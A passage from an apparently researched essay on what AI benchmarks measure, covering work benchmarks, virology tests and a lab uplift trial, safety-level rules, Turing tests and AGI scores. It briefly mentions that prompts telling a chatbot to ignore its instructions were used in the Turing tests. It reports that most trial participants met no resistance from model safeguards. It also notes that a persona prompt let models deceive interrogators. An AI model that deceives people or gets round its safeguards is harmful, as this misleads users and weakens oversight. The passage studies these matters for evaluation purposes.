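The scoring rules also differ, but that probably doesn't explain the gap. On GDPval, a deliverable loses if it is even slightly worse than the professional's. The index's rule is more lenient as written, since it fails work that falls short of the brief or is "significantly" worse than the freelancer's. Patwardhan and colleagues also asked experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. The experts considered about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, and the rest at least acceptable. If that holds for all its losses, around 82% of GPT-5's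 GDPval deliverables were at least acceptable. Judging work on both benchmarks by acceptability would then widen the gap, with 82% on GDPval and 1.7% on the index.

The result can also depend on how closely the evaluator inspects the work. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A client who looked only at the picture might have been satisfied at first.

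### Whether one name fits both

Under Bridgman's rule that different operations define different concepts, GDPval and the index measure two different things, which should not both be called "economically valuable work". The rule is sensible here, because in early 2026 one benchmark supported the claim that AI matches professionals at valuable work and the other supported the claim that it fails at nearly all of it. Someone who heard only one of these claims would have been badly misled.

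The two teams also mean different things by "valuable". OpenAI chose occupations by their total pay, while most of the index's projects have a price that a client paid. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject OpenAI's approach, arguing that AI will earn most of its early revenue in a few fields such as chip design and finance. The best model scores 12% on their benchmark, which covers those fields. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports a top score of 75.5% on APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law. These percentages come from different tasks and pass marks, so averaging them would be meaningless.

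The two benchmarks could still measure a common ability despite their different percentages. As with intelligence tests, the evidence for this would be that both rank models in much the same order.

The available comparisons suggest that the two measures rank models in the same order, but the evidence is very thin. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 scored nearly 150 points higher than GPT-5.2 on the company's version of GDPval, and Opus 4.6 also did better on the index. In June, Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 4.8 first and GPT-5.5 second, which matches their order on the index. If the rankings were unrelated, both pairs would still match a quarter of the time. The index results also rest on very few successes. Opus 4.6 completed four more projects than GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.8 completed five more than GPT-5.5, so a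 different sample of projects could easily have reversed either order.

A convincing test would need a few dozen models of similar age. The two benchmarks would also have to agree more closely with each other than either does with, say, a mathematics test. Otherwise, both might reflect only general capability, which could just as well be labeled "reasoning" as "valuable work".

Another experiment would be to swap the scoring rules. GDPval's graders could rank the index's deliverables blind, and the index's evaluators could decide which GDPval deliverables a client would accept. This would show how much of the difference comes from the tasks and how much from the judging.

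The Center for AI Safety has done something similar with two ways of judging the same projects. It built an AI judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them, and set its threshold so that it passed about as many deliverables from four earlier systems as human evaluators had, roughly 3%. On newer models the two procedures came apart:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
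|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A reader could therefore use either procedure to find out which model is better, but could not treat them as interchangeable for estimating how much work a model can take over, because their numbers agreed only for the systems used to set the threshold. This result shows why Bridgman regarded a shared name as only a convenience.

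### Adoption, time and jobs

Neither benchmark tests models in deployment. The model gets one set of instructions and submits its work once, whereas a client can answer questions and ask for changes. Both benchmarks also leave out work that depends on dealing with other people. Brand and Burnham expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but mainly for delegating separate tasks, and they expect people to spend more of their time planning and checking.

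OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) relates GDPval scores to business customers' use of the company's most capable reasoning models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that the study compared 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and sales, and found that the share of requests going to frontier models tended to grow faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. The correlation was 0.34.

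The study compares departments over the same model release, so differences in release date can't produce the correlation. But a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation, and with 19 departments the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relation. The study also measures how much people use the models, not how much they gain from them, and covers only OpenAI's customers. The researchers conclude that benchmarks may help forecast use but leave out other influences on it.

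For time saved, there are only calculations. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who tries the model once, checks the result, and does the task by hand if it isn't good enough. A task took 404 minutes by hand on average, and checking took 109. If GPT-5 succeeds 39% of the time, the expected total is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

where 4.5 minutes is the model's own working time. That saves 44 minutes, or 11%. With GPT-4o, which succeeded only 12.5% of the time, the professional would lose an hour. The break-even success rate is about 28%. Nobody watched professionals work this way, and the calculation ignores the cost of serious mistakes that the check misses.

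The same arithmetic shows that the two scores, compared directly, are a poor guide to time saved. The index's evaluators took 11 minutes on average to judge a deliverable. Suppose a client could do the same, and that Fable 5's 15.8% success rate holds for projects of every length. Trying the model first would then save more than four hours on an average project of 28.9 hours. That is far more than GPT-5 saves on a GDPval task, even though GPT-5 has the higher score. Real clients would probably take longer to judge a deliverable, because they wouldn't have a finished professional version to compare it with.

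No study seems to relate either benchmark's scores to measured time savings, pay or employment. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI's effects on the American labour market and on productivity have been small so far. Small effects are compatible with high scores, since most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* mentions the index alongside more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, but the dashboard estimates lost wages from the job cuts and salaries, not from the index.

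Most of the index's projects came from Upwork freelancers, so Upwork's records would be a good place to look for a link. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. If the index has predictive validity for this market, demand for human freelancers should change soonest in the categories where agents complete the most projects.

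## Virology test scores and laboratory performance

Developers test language models for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a high score on these tests is a reason for concern. The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test, which came out in 2025 and led to reports that AI outperforms expert virologists. Companies use such results to decide which safeguards a new model needs. Researchers have since run a randomised trial to measure how much models from that year helped beginners in a real laboratory.

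### What "outperforms expert virologists" means

Chow reports in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that the test's creators worked with virologists to write questions that nobody could answer with a search engine. The creators included researchers at the Center for AI Safety and at SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. In a typical question, a researcher describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. The answer often depends on know-how that laboratory workers learn from colleagues and rarely write down. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise.

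Both figures look low because the scoring is strict. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time. If the errors are independent, the virologist will get the whole question right 0.78⁶, or about 23%, of the time. Someone who judges 87% of the statements correctly will score about 43%. A fairly modest difference in knowledge can therefore nearly double the score.

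The experts answered written questions in their own fields, with 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. "Outperforms expert virologists" means that o3 chose exactly the right set of statements more often than 94% of them did under those conditions. A virologist whose experiment had failed would normally ask a colleague or try something and see what happened, but the test allowed neither.

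Developers don't all use the same version of the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the questions that require images, which are 172 of the 279, and warns against reading its result as a score on the full benchmark. It also describes the test as a measure of knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

A model's knowledge matters for misuse only if someone can use it. Zhang and colleagues gave the test to novices from fields such as English and philosophy, who answered some questions with several language models and others with only the internet. They scored 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without, compared with 22.2% for experts. Only ten people took the written tests, but the difference is large. It shows that novices can use a model's knowledge to answer written questions, although on most of the study's tests the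 best model scored higher alone than the novices did with help.

### The trial at Active Site

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks without human guidance. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

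The researchers chose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, partly for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The companies' filters for dangerous biology were switched off. The main outcome was completing three core tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
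| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main outcome, but the difference was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.759). It had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. Cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing) came closest, with p = 0.059. Among people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture difference was significant (p = 0.025). This result deserves less weight because the researchers made several comparisons and because excluding people after randomisation can unbalance the groups.

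Hong and colleagues also looked at how far people got. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. After seeing how few people had completed the tasks, the researchers combined all five in one statistical model. They estimated that language models would multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They concluded that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase completion of complex laboratory procedures but were associated with a modest benefit.

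### No effect, or none detected

The trial was too small because success was rarer than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. With a true rate near 6.6% in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. The trial would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

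The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut novices' chances of success to about a quarter, multiplied them by about two and a half, or had an effect anywhere in between. Showing no effect would require an interval narrow enough to exclude every difference large enough to matter.

The trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points, because so few people finished in either group. A standard approximation gives a range for this difference from about 10 points lower with models to 7 points higher. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict them, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median predictions were 12% without models and 27% with them, a gain of 15 points, which is outside that range. At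 27%, about 21 people in the group with models would have finished, but only four did. Virologists' median predictions were the furthest from the results, at 30% without models and 40% with them.

The trial is good evidence against the large gain that most experts expected from those models, but it leaves open whether they gave a small one. A small gain could still matter if many people tried.

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents what the trial implied about real outbreaks. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the results. Their median estimate was 0.7% if a future trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without. These are opinions about something nobody can test by experiment, but they suggest that informed people see laboratory success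 as a real but imprecise indicator of the danger.

### Why high scores gave so little help

The usual explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that text can't teach. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits that view. But the researchers had expected the cell culture task to be hard for this reason, and more than half of the internet group managed it. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by SecureBio scientists (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), warns against relying on inexperience for security.

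A reanalysis of one core task suggests that bad advice was also to blame. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The task began with planning that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56, about half, had gone into the laboratory with a workable plan, which raises the success rate at the hands-on stage to 41%. Those 29 were probably more careful than the others, so 41% may be too high for novices in general.

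Those errors are hard to reconcile with the test score, because a knowledgeable model should help most with planning on a computer. One possible reason is that specialists wrote the test questions and knew which details to include. Novices often don't, and they can't easily recognise a wrong answer. Bean and colleagues similarly found in their medical advice trial that people using the models did worse than the models alone. The novices in the laboratory also left some of the models' abilities unused. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, whereas more than 60% of the questions on the full virology test include one. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not detectably more likely to succeed at cell culture, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap between test scores and laboratory performance.

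Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better than the older models did. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect today, but the evidence comes from checking the models' advice, not from watching novices act on it. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. After seeing the first results, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These predictions may be an overcorrection, since the respondents had overestimated the models the first time.

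This trial, like the Penda trials and METR's developer trials, did not compare models with different scores, so repeating it would not show whether a model with a higher virology score helps more in the laboratory. With completion rates near 5%, a trial comparing such models would need far more than 153 people.

### Safeguards assigned by rule

AI companies had to decide what to do about these models before any of this evidence existed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes dangerous abilities, called capability thresholds, and requires stronger protections for any model that reaches one. The company calls its sets of protections AI Safety Levels. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) summarises the threshold for level 3 (ASL-3) as covering models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain,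 and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic first applied these protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they are meant to make the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Other AI systems monitor users' questions and the model's answers, and block a narrow class of dangerous material. More than 100 security controls protect the weights.

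Anthropic labeled Claude Opus 4 an ASL-3 model because it could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a weapon. It had not determined that the model could, though many people would take the label to mean that. Anthropic's policy also requires the higher protections when the company has not established that a model is far enough below the threshold, and the company may apply them earlier as a precaution.

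OpenAI uses a similar system, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists biological and chemical capabilities among the areas it tracks. A model counts as "High" in that area if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it treated the system as High but said it had no definitive evidence that the system met this definition. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three models in its new GPT-5.6 family as High, including Luna, the smallest, fastest and cheapest (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

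These labels have consequences because a company has adopted a rule, and they would have them even if they predicted nothing. If a company required extra safeguards for every model whose name began with C, those models would reliably have more blocked answers and tighter security, but the letter would be no better than chance as a guide to danger. The rule also makes the label harder to check. If people misuse High models less often than others, that would not show that the label was wrong, because the safeguards may be working.

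### Acting on a weak predictor

The case for acting anyway is that failing to protect a dangerous model might contribute to a pandemic, whereas protecting a harmless one costs money and frustrates some biologists. Suppose safeguards cost $100 million a year and an outbreak would cost $1 trillion. The safeguards pay for themselves if they lower the annual chance of an outbreak by 0.01 percentage points, a twentieth of the 0.2% that forecasters gave after seeing the trial. OpenAI reasons similarly, acknowledging that its assessments "can’t definitively predict real-world misuse" but wanting to be ready given the stakes.

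This argument depends on the safeguards working. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with models showed no sign of trouble getting past them. If safeguards prevent only a tenth of the misuse they target, the risk from the model has to be ten times as large as it would with fully effective safeguards to justify the same spending.

The argument also makes the test largely unnecessary for deciding whether to apply safeguards. If a tiny chance of disaster is enough to justify them, a company should apply them to any capable model without waiting for its virology score. A test is useful for this decision only if some result would change it. Ho and Berg think a low score could once change the decision, because a model that does badly on such tests probably adds little danger, whereas a high score is ambiguous.

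An example with invented numbers shows why the two results differ so much. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model could help a novice make a weapon. Suppose also that a model that could help would beat the experts on the test 98% of the time, while a model that couldn't would beat them half the time. A low score then reduces the chance of danger from 10% to about 0.4%, while a high score raises it only to about 18%. The test is therefore more useful for ruling out danger than for establishing it. Now that leading models regularly outscore the experts, the test can seldom rule out danger, and the High category no longer distinguishes these models from one another.

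Critics conclude that companies and governments are misdirecting their effort. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues for working out precisely how a model would increase the risk of physical harm, and for assessments with proper controls and realistic conditions, instead of mandatory tests that lack validity. Ho and Berg note that making a biological weapon may require a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, and that the companies' tests hardly address this obstacle. If access to equipment is the main obstacle, controlling that access might reduce the danger more than adding another filter to a chatbot. The thresholds also bind only the companies that adopt them. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published information on whether four of the eight developers they examined had tested for biological risk.

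The criticism applies more strongly to the tests than to the safeguards. Ho and Berg themselves found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified because the danger was plausible and the available tests could not rule it out. The laboratory trial, published nine months later, doesn't overturn that judgement, because it did not rule out a modest effect from the 2025 models and did not test how much models can help trained scientists.

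One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies apply to each new model between trials. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the Virology Capabilities Test, but four leading models came out while the trial was running. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can release it and tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, but a company that publishes its model's weights can't take them back, so it would need the trial's result before release.

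## The Turing test and artificial general intelligence scores

People also use tests to decide whether a machine thinks, or whether it has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do the full range of human mental work. These labels are much broader than "can fix software bugs", so they are harder to support with a single test result. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the first such test in 1950, and by the 2020s AGI had become a term in a commercial contract.

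### What Turing proposed

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a parlour game. He argued that defining "think" by ordinary usage would mean answering the original question by opinion poll, which he considered absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in separate rooms and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took one player's place. In the version that later became standard, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and must identify the person.

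French (2000), in *The Turing Test*, calls the test an "elegant operational definition of thinking". Under that definition, passing the test is all it takes for a machine to count as thinking. Turing doesn't seem to have wanted to define thinking. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes a 1952 radio broadcast in which he declined to give a definition, adding that he could say little more than that thinking was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head".

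In *An analysis of the Turing test* (1976), the philosopher James Moor instead treated passing as inductive evidence of intelligence. If a machine passed a rigorous test, we would have good reason to infer that it was intelligent, but we could withdraw the inference if we learned something that counted against it. On Moor's reading, unlike the operational one, it makes sense to ask whether a machine that passed really thinks, and the answer depends on what else is true of the machine.

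The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* describes a third reading, in which people's responses to a machine in the imitation game partly determine whether it thinks. On this reading, a machine could count as thinking partly because its judges were easy to fool.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the Turing test without any intelligence. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagined a team of programmers listing every such conversation in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Block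 thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every clever remark it made.

The example refutes the operational reading, because that reading implies that the machine thinks. Block also used it against more careful definitions that equate intelligence with the capacity to reply sensibly to anything an interrogator might type, since the machine has that capacity too.

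Moor's reading survives because it treats passing the test as evidence of intelligence. Evidence only has to be reliable for machines that might exist, while a definition has to hold for every possible machine, and nobody could build Block's machine. Even if an interrogator had only 10,000 plausible things to type at each turn, a conversation of 20 turns could go in 10⁸⁰ ways, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Anyone who meets a real machine that passes can therefore rule out Block's explanation.

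Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. Ben-Yami disagrees in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

A lookup table is easy to build for an ordinary benchmark, since the answers to 500 multiple-choice questions fit on one page. Building one for conversation is impractical. An interrogator who makes up questions on the spot is therefore a much better safeguard against memorised answers, which is one reason researchers still run Turing tests.

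### Language models take the test

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a three-party version of the Turing test at UC San Diego. They first reported it in a 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The 2026 journal version has a more exact title, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*.

The participants were 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

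Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 with two kinds of prompt. In the basic prompt, they told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it background information, including recent news. In the other, they also told it to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o, with the basic prompt, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father.

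The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI system as the human.

| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at picking the person. GPT-4.5 with the persona passed, and interrogators picked it as the person more often than they picked the real people. In a later experiment with 15-minute games, interrogators picked GPT-5 in 59% of games, Llama 3.1 in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Both language models used the persona.

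Whether a model passes depends on the number of games as well as its win rate. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 won 32 of 76 games among the Prolific participants, which counts as a pass in that group because it is not significantly below half. At the same win rate over four times as many games, the shortfall would have been clearly significant, and GPT-4.5 would have failed. Including ELIZA shows that the interrogators weren't simply guessing, but it doesn't establish how many games a fair test needs.

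Turing's paper also suggests a lower threshold. He predicted that in about fifty years, interrogators would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. A machine could meet that standard by winning 30% of its games, which GPT-4.5 did even without the persona.

### What passing predicts

These win rates are a poor measure of intelligence in the ordinary sense. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although GPT-4o can pass a medical licensing exam and ELIZA mostly rearranges what people type. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without adding to its knowledge or reasoning ability.

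Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so most weren't looking for intelligence. They were most accurate when they typed something strange or tried a standard trick for breaking chatbots, such as telling the system to ignore its instructions. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. Lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness to be human. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

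Jones and Bergen deny that the models won through superficial tricks. They argue that a model may lose for superficial reasons, but to pass it must seem more human than about half of the real people it is compared with. This argument is only partly convincing, because they also suggest that GPT-4.5 beat real people by fitting interrogators' expectations of what people are like, and slang and spelling mistakes could help a great deal with that. As they point out, the human witnesses might have done equally well if someone had told them to act like a 19-year-old who uses slang.

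The test is more closely connected to deception, because a model wins by making a stranger believe something false in a short chat, which is also what a fraudster would want it to do. Jones and Bergen expect that models like these could be used for fraud and misinformation, and could replace people in work that consists of brief exchanges. They did not measure any of these outcomes, and nobody seems to have compared models' win rates with them. The rates might understate the danger, because every interrogator knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine, while most people who get a message from a stranger have no such warning.

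In a larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests of whether 37 AI agents could pass as human in six tasks, including conversation, word association and estimating colours. If the agents that pass in conversation also tend to pass in the other tasks, "humanlike" would describe a more general ability than chatting.

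### Requiring every test or adding up the scores

Because the Turing test says so little about what else a system can do, later definitions of AGI usually combine several tests. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a long-running question about when someone will announce the first general AI system. To count, a single system must meet four conditions:

- It passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio.
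- It controls a robot that assembles a complicated model car from instructions.
- It averages 90% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and gets at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Some of these conditions are much harder than others. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of reasoning benchmarks, reports that language models score above 90% in many MMLU subjects. But the longest games in Jones and Bergen's study lasted 15 minutes and used only text. Because a system must meet every condition, it can't make up for a weakness in one with strength in another. The date of "general AI" therefore depends on whichever condition takes longest to meet, which could easily be the model car condition.

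*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) instead adds up scores from ten domains. It defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, and each counts for 10% of the total to prioritise breadth. A score of 100% signifies AGI. The table gives the paper's results for two models, with each domain scored out of ten.

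| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers this a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects to the equal weights. A system with 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage gets nine points from the two together, and Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent. The objection doesn't affect the definition of AGI, because a system reaches 100% only with full marks in every domain, whatever the weights are. The weights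 matter when people treat GPT-5's 57% as a measure of its progress toward AGI.

### Two systems that both score 50%

Suppose one system scores 50% in all ten domains, and another scores 100% in five and 0% in the other five. Both score 50% overall. If the second system's strengths are knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and working memory, it could be an excellent research assistant for someone who works from written documents, but it could not look at a photograph, follow a phone call or remember yesterday's instructions. The first system could attempt all of these tasks but might not do any of them well enough to be useful.

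There are 252 ways to choose which five domains get full marks, so 252 different systems would have this kind of uneven profile and the same total. Only 21 of them could do a job that needs full marks in three particular domains.

A different average, such as the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together), would separate the two systems. The geometric mean is 50% for the even system and zero for the uneven one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also proposes replacing the simple average, with a measure that accounts for how consistent the scores are across domains. But a measure that penalizes gaps heavily can obscure improvement. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean is zero, the same as GPT-4's, although it improved on GPT-4 in seven of the ten domains.

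Like hage, the ten-domain total adds nothing for someone who already has the scores behind it. It could still be a good summary if models that score high in one domain tend to score high in the others. If every pair of domains has a correlation of 0.6 and their scores vary equally, the total accounts for 64% of the variation in any one domain. A buyer who needs a model for mathematics could then reasonably start with the highest total. If the domains are uncorrelated, the total accounts for only 10%, and the buyer should ignore it and look at the mathematics score.

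Two models are too few to estimate these correlations, but they suggest that the domains don't all improve together. Of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4, 19 points came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing, while speed and both kinds of long-term memory didn't improve. The strong correlations in the leaderboard studies that Kearns discusses came mostly from written tasks, so they give some support for adding up scores for knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning, but they don't justify including hearing or memory.

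Researchers sometimes use the wrong evidence to judge whether abilities are independent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* argues that broad knowledge and fluid reasoning are "orthogonal" because language models scored over 90% on much of MMLU but under 20% on a reasoning benchmark. That gap only shows that the reasoning benchmark was harder. If five models scored 80, 82, 84, 86 and 88 on the first test and 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 on the second, the scores would correlate perfectly. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reduces the ten domains to two dimensions and leaves out vision and hearing, but it groups them by theory rather than by how scores vary across models.

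The total also depends on which abilities are included. The version of the human model that this last paper describes has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. If they had included those six and GPT-5 had scored zero on them, its total would have been 36%.

### ARC-AGI and its new versions

The reasoning benchmark on which models scored under 20% was ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI series began in 2019 with puzzles by the researcher François Chollet. In the first two versions, a system sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to an unstated rule and must apply that rule to a new grid. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) explains that the system sees a grid and a list of allowed actions, but gets no rules or goal.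 Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. To score 100%, it must complete every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, doesn't claim that a perfect score means AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The Foundation uses the benchmarks to measure the remaining gap between AI systems and that standard.

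By that measure the gap shrank very quickly. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects the model to the game, and 99.9% with a different one. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports similar gaps in December:

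| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The adapter lets a model remember what it has already worked out, but doesn't tell it how to solve anything. The harness that Zeng and colleagues built contributes more, because it makes the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. They report about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. "100% on ARC-AGI-3" alone doesn't show how much help the model had.

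The harness also affects what a low score means. OpenAI's staff were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, because it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI traces much of the problem to settings that control what the model remembers. The model's 7.78% score in July therefore partly reflected its memory settings and did not prove that it couldn't reason about new problems.

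Faisal reports that the winning system in the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24.03% a year earlier. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small can't store much knowledge about the world, so a moderate score on this benchmark evidently doesn't require general ability.

### Whether the goalposts moved

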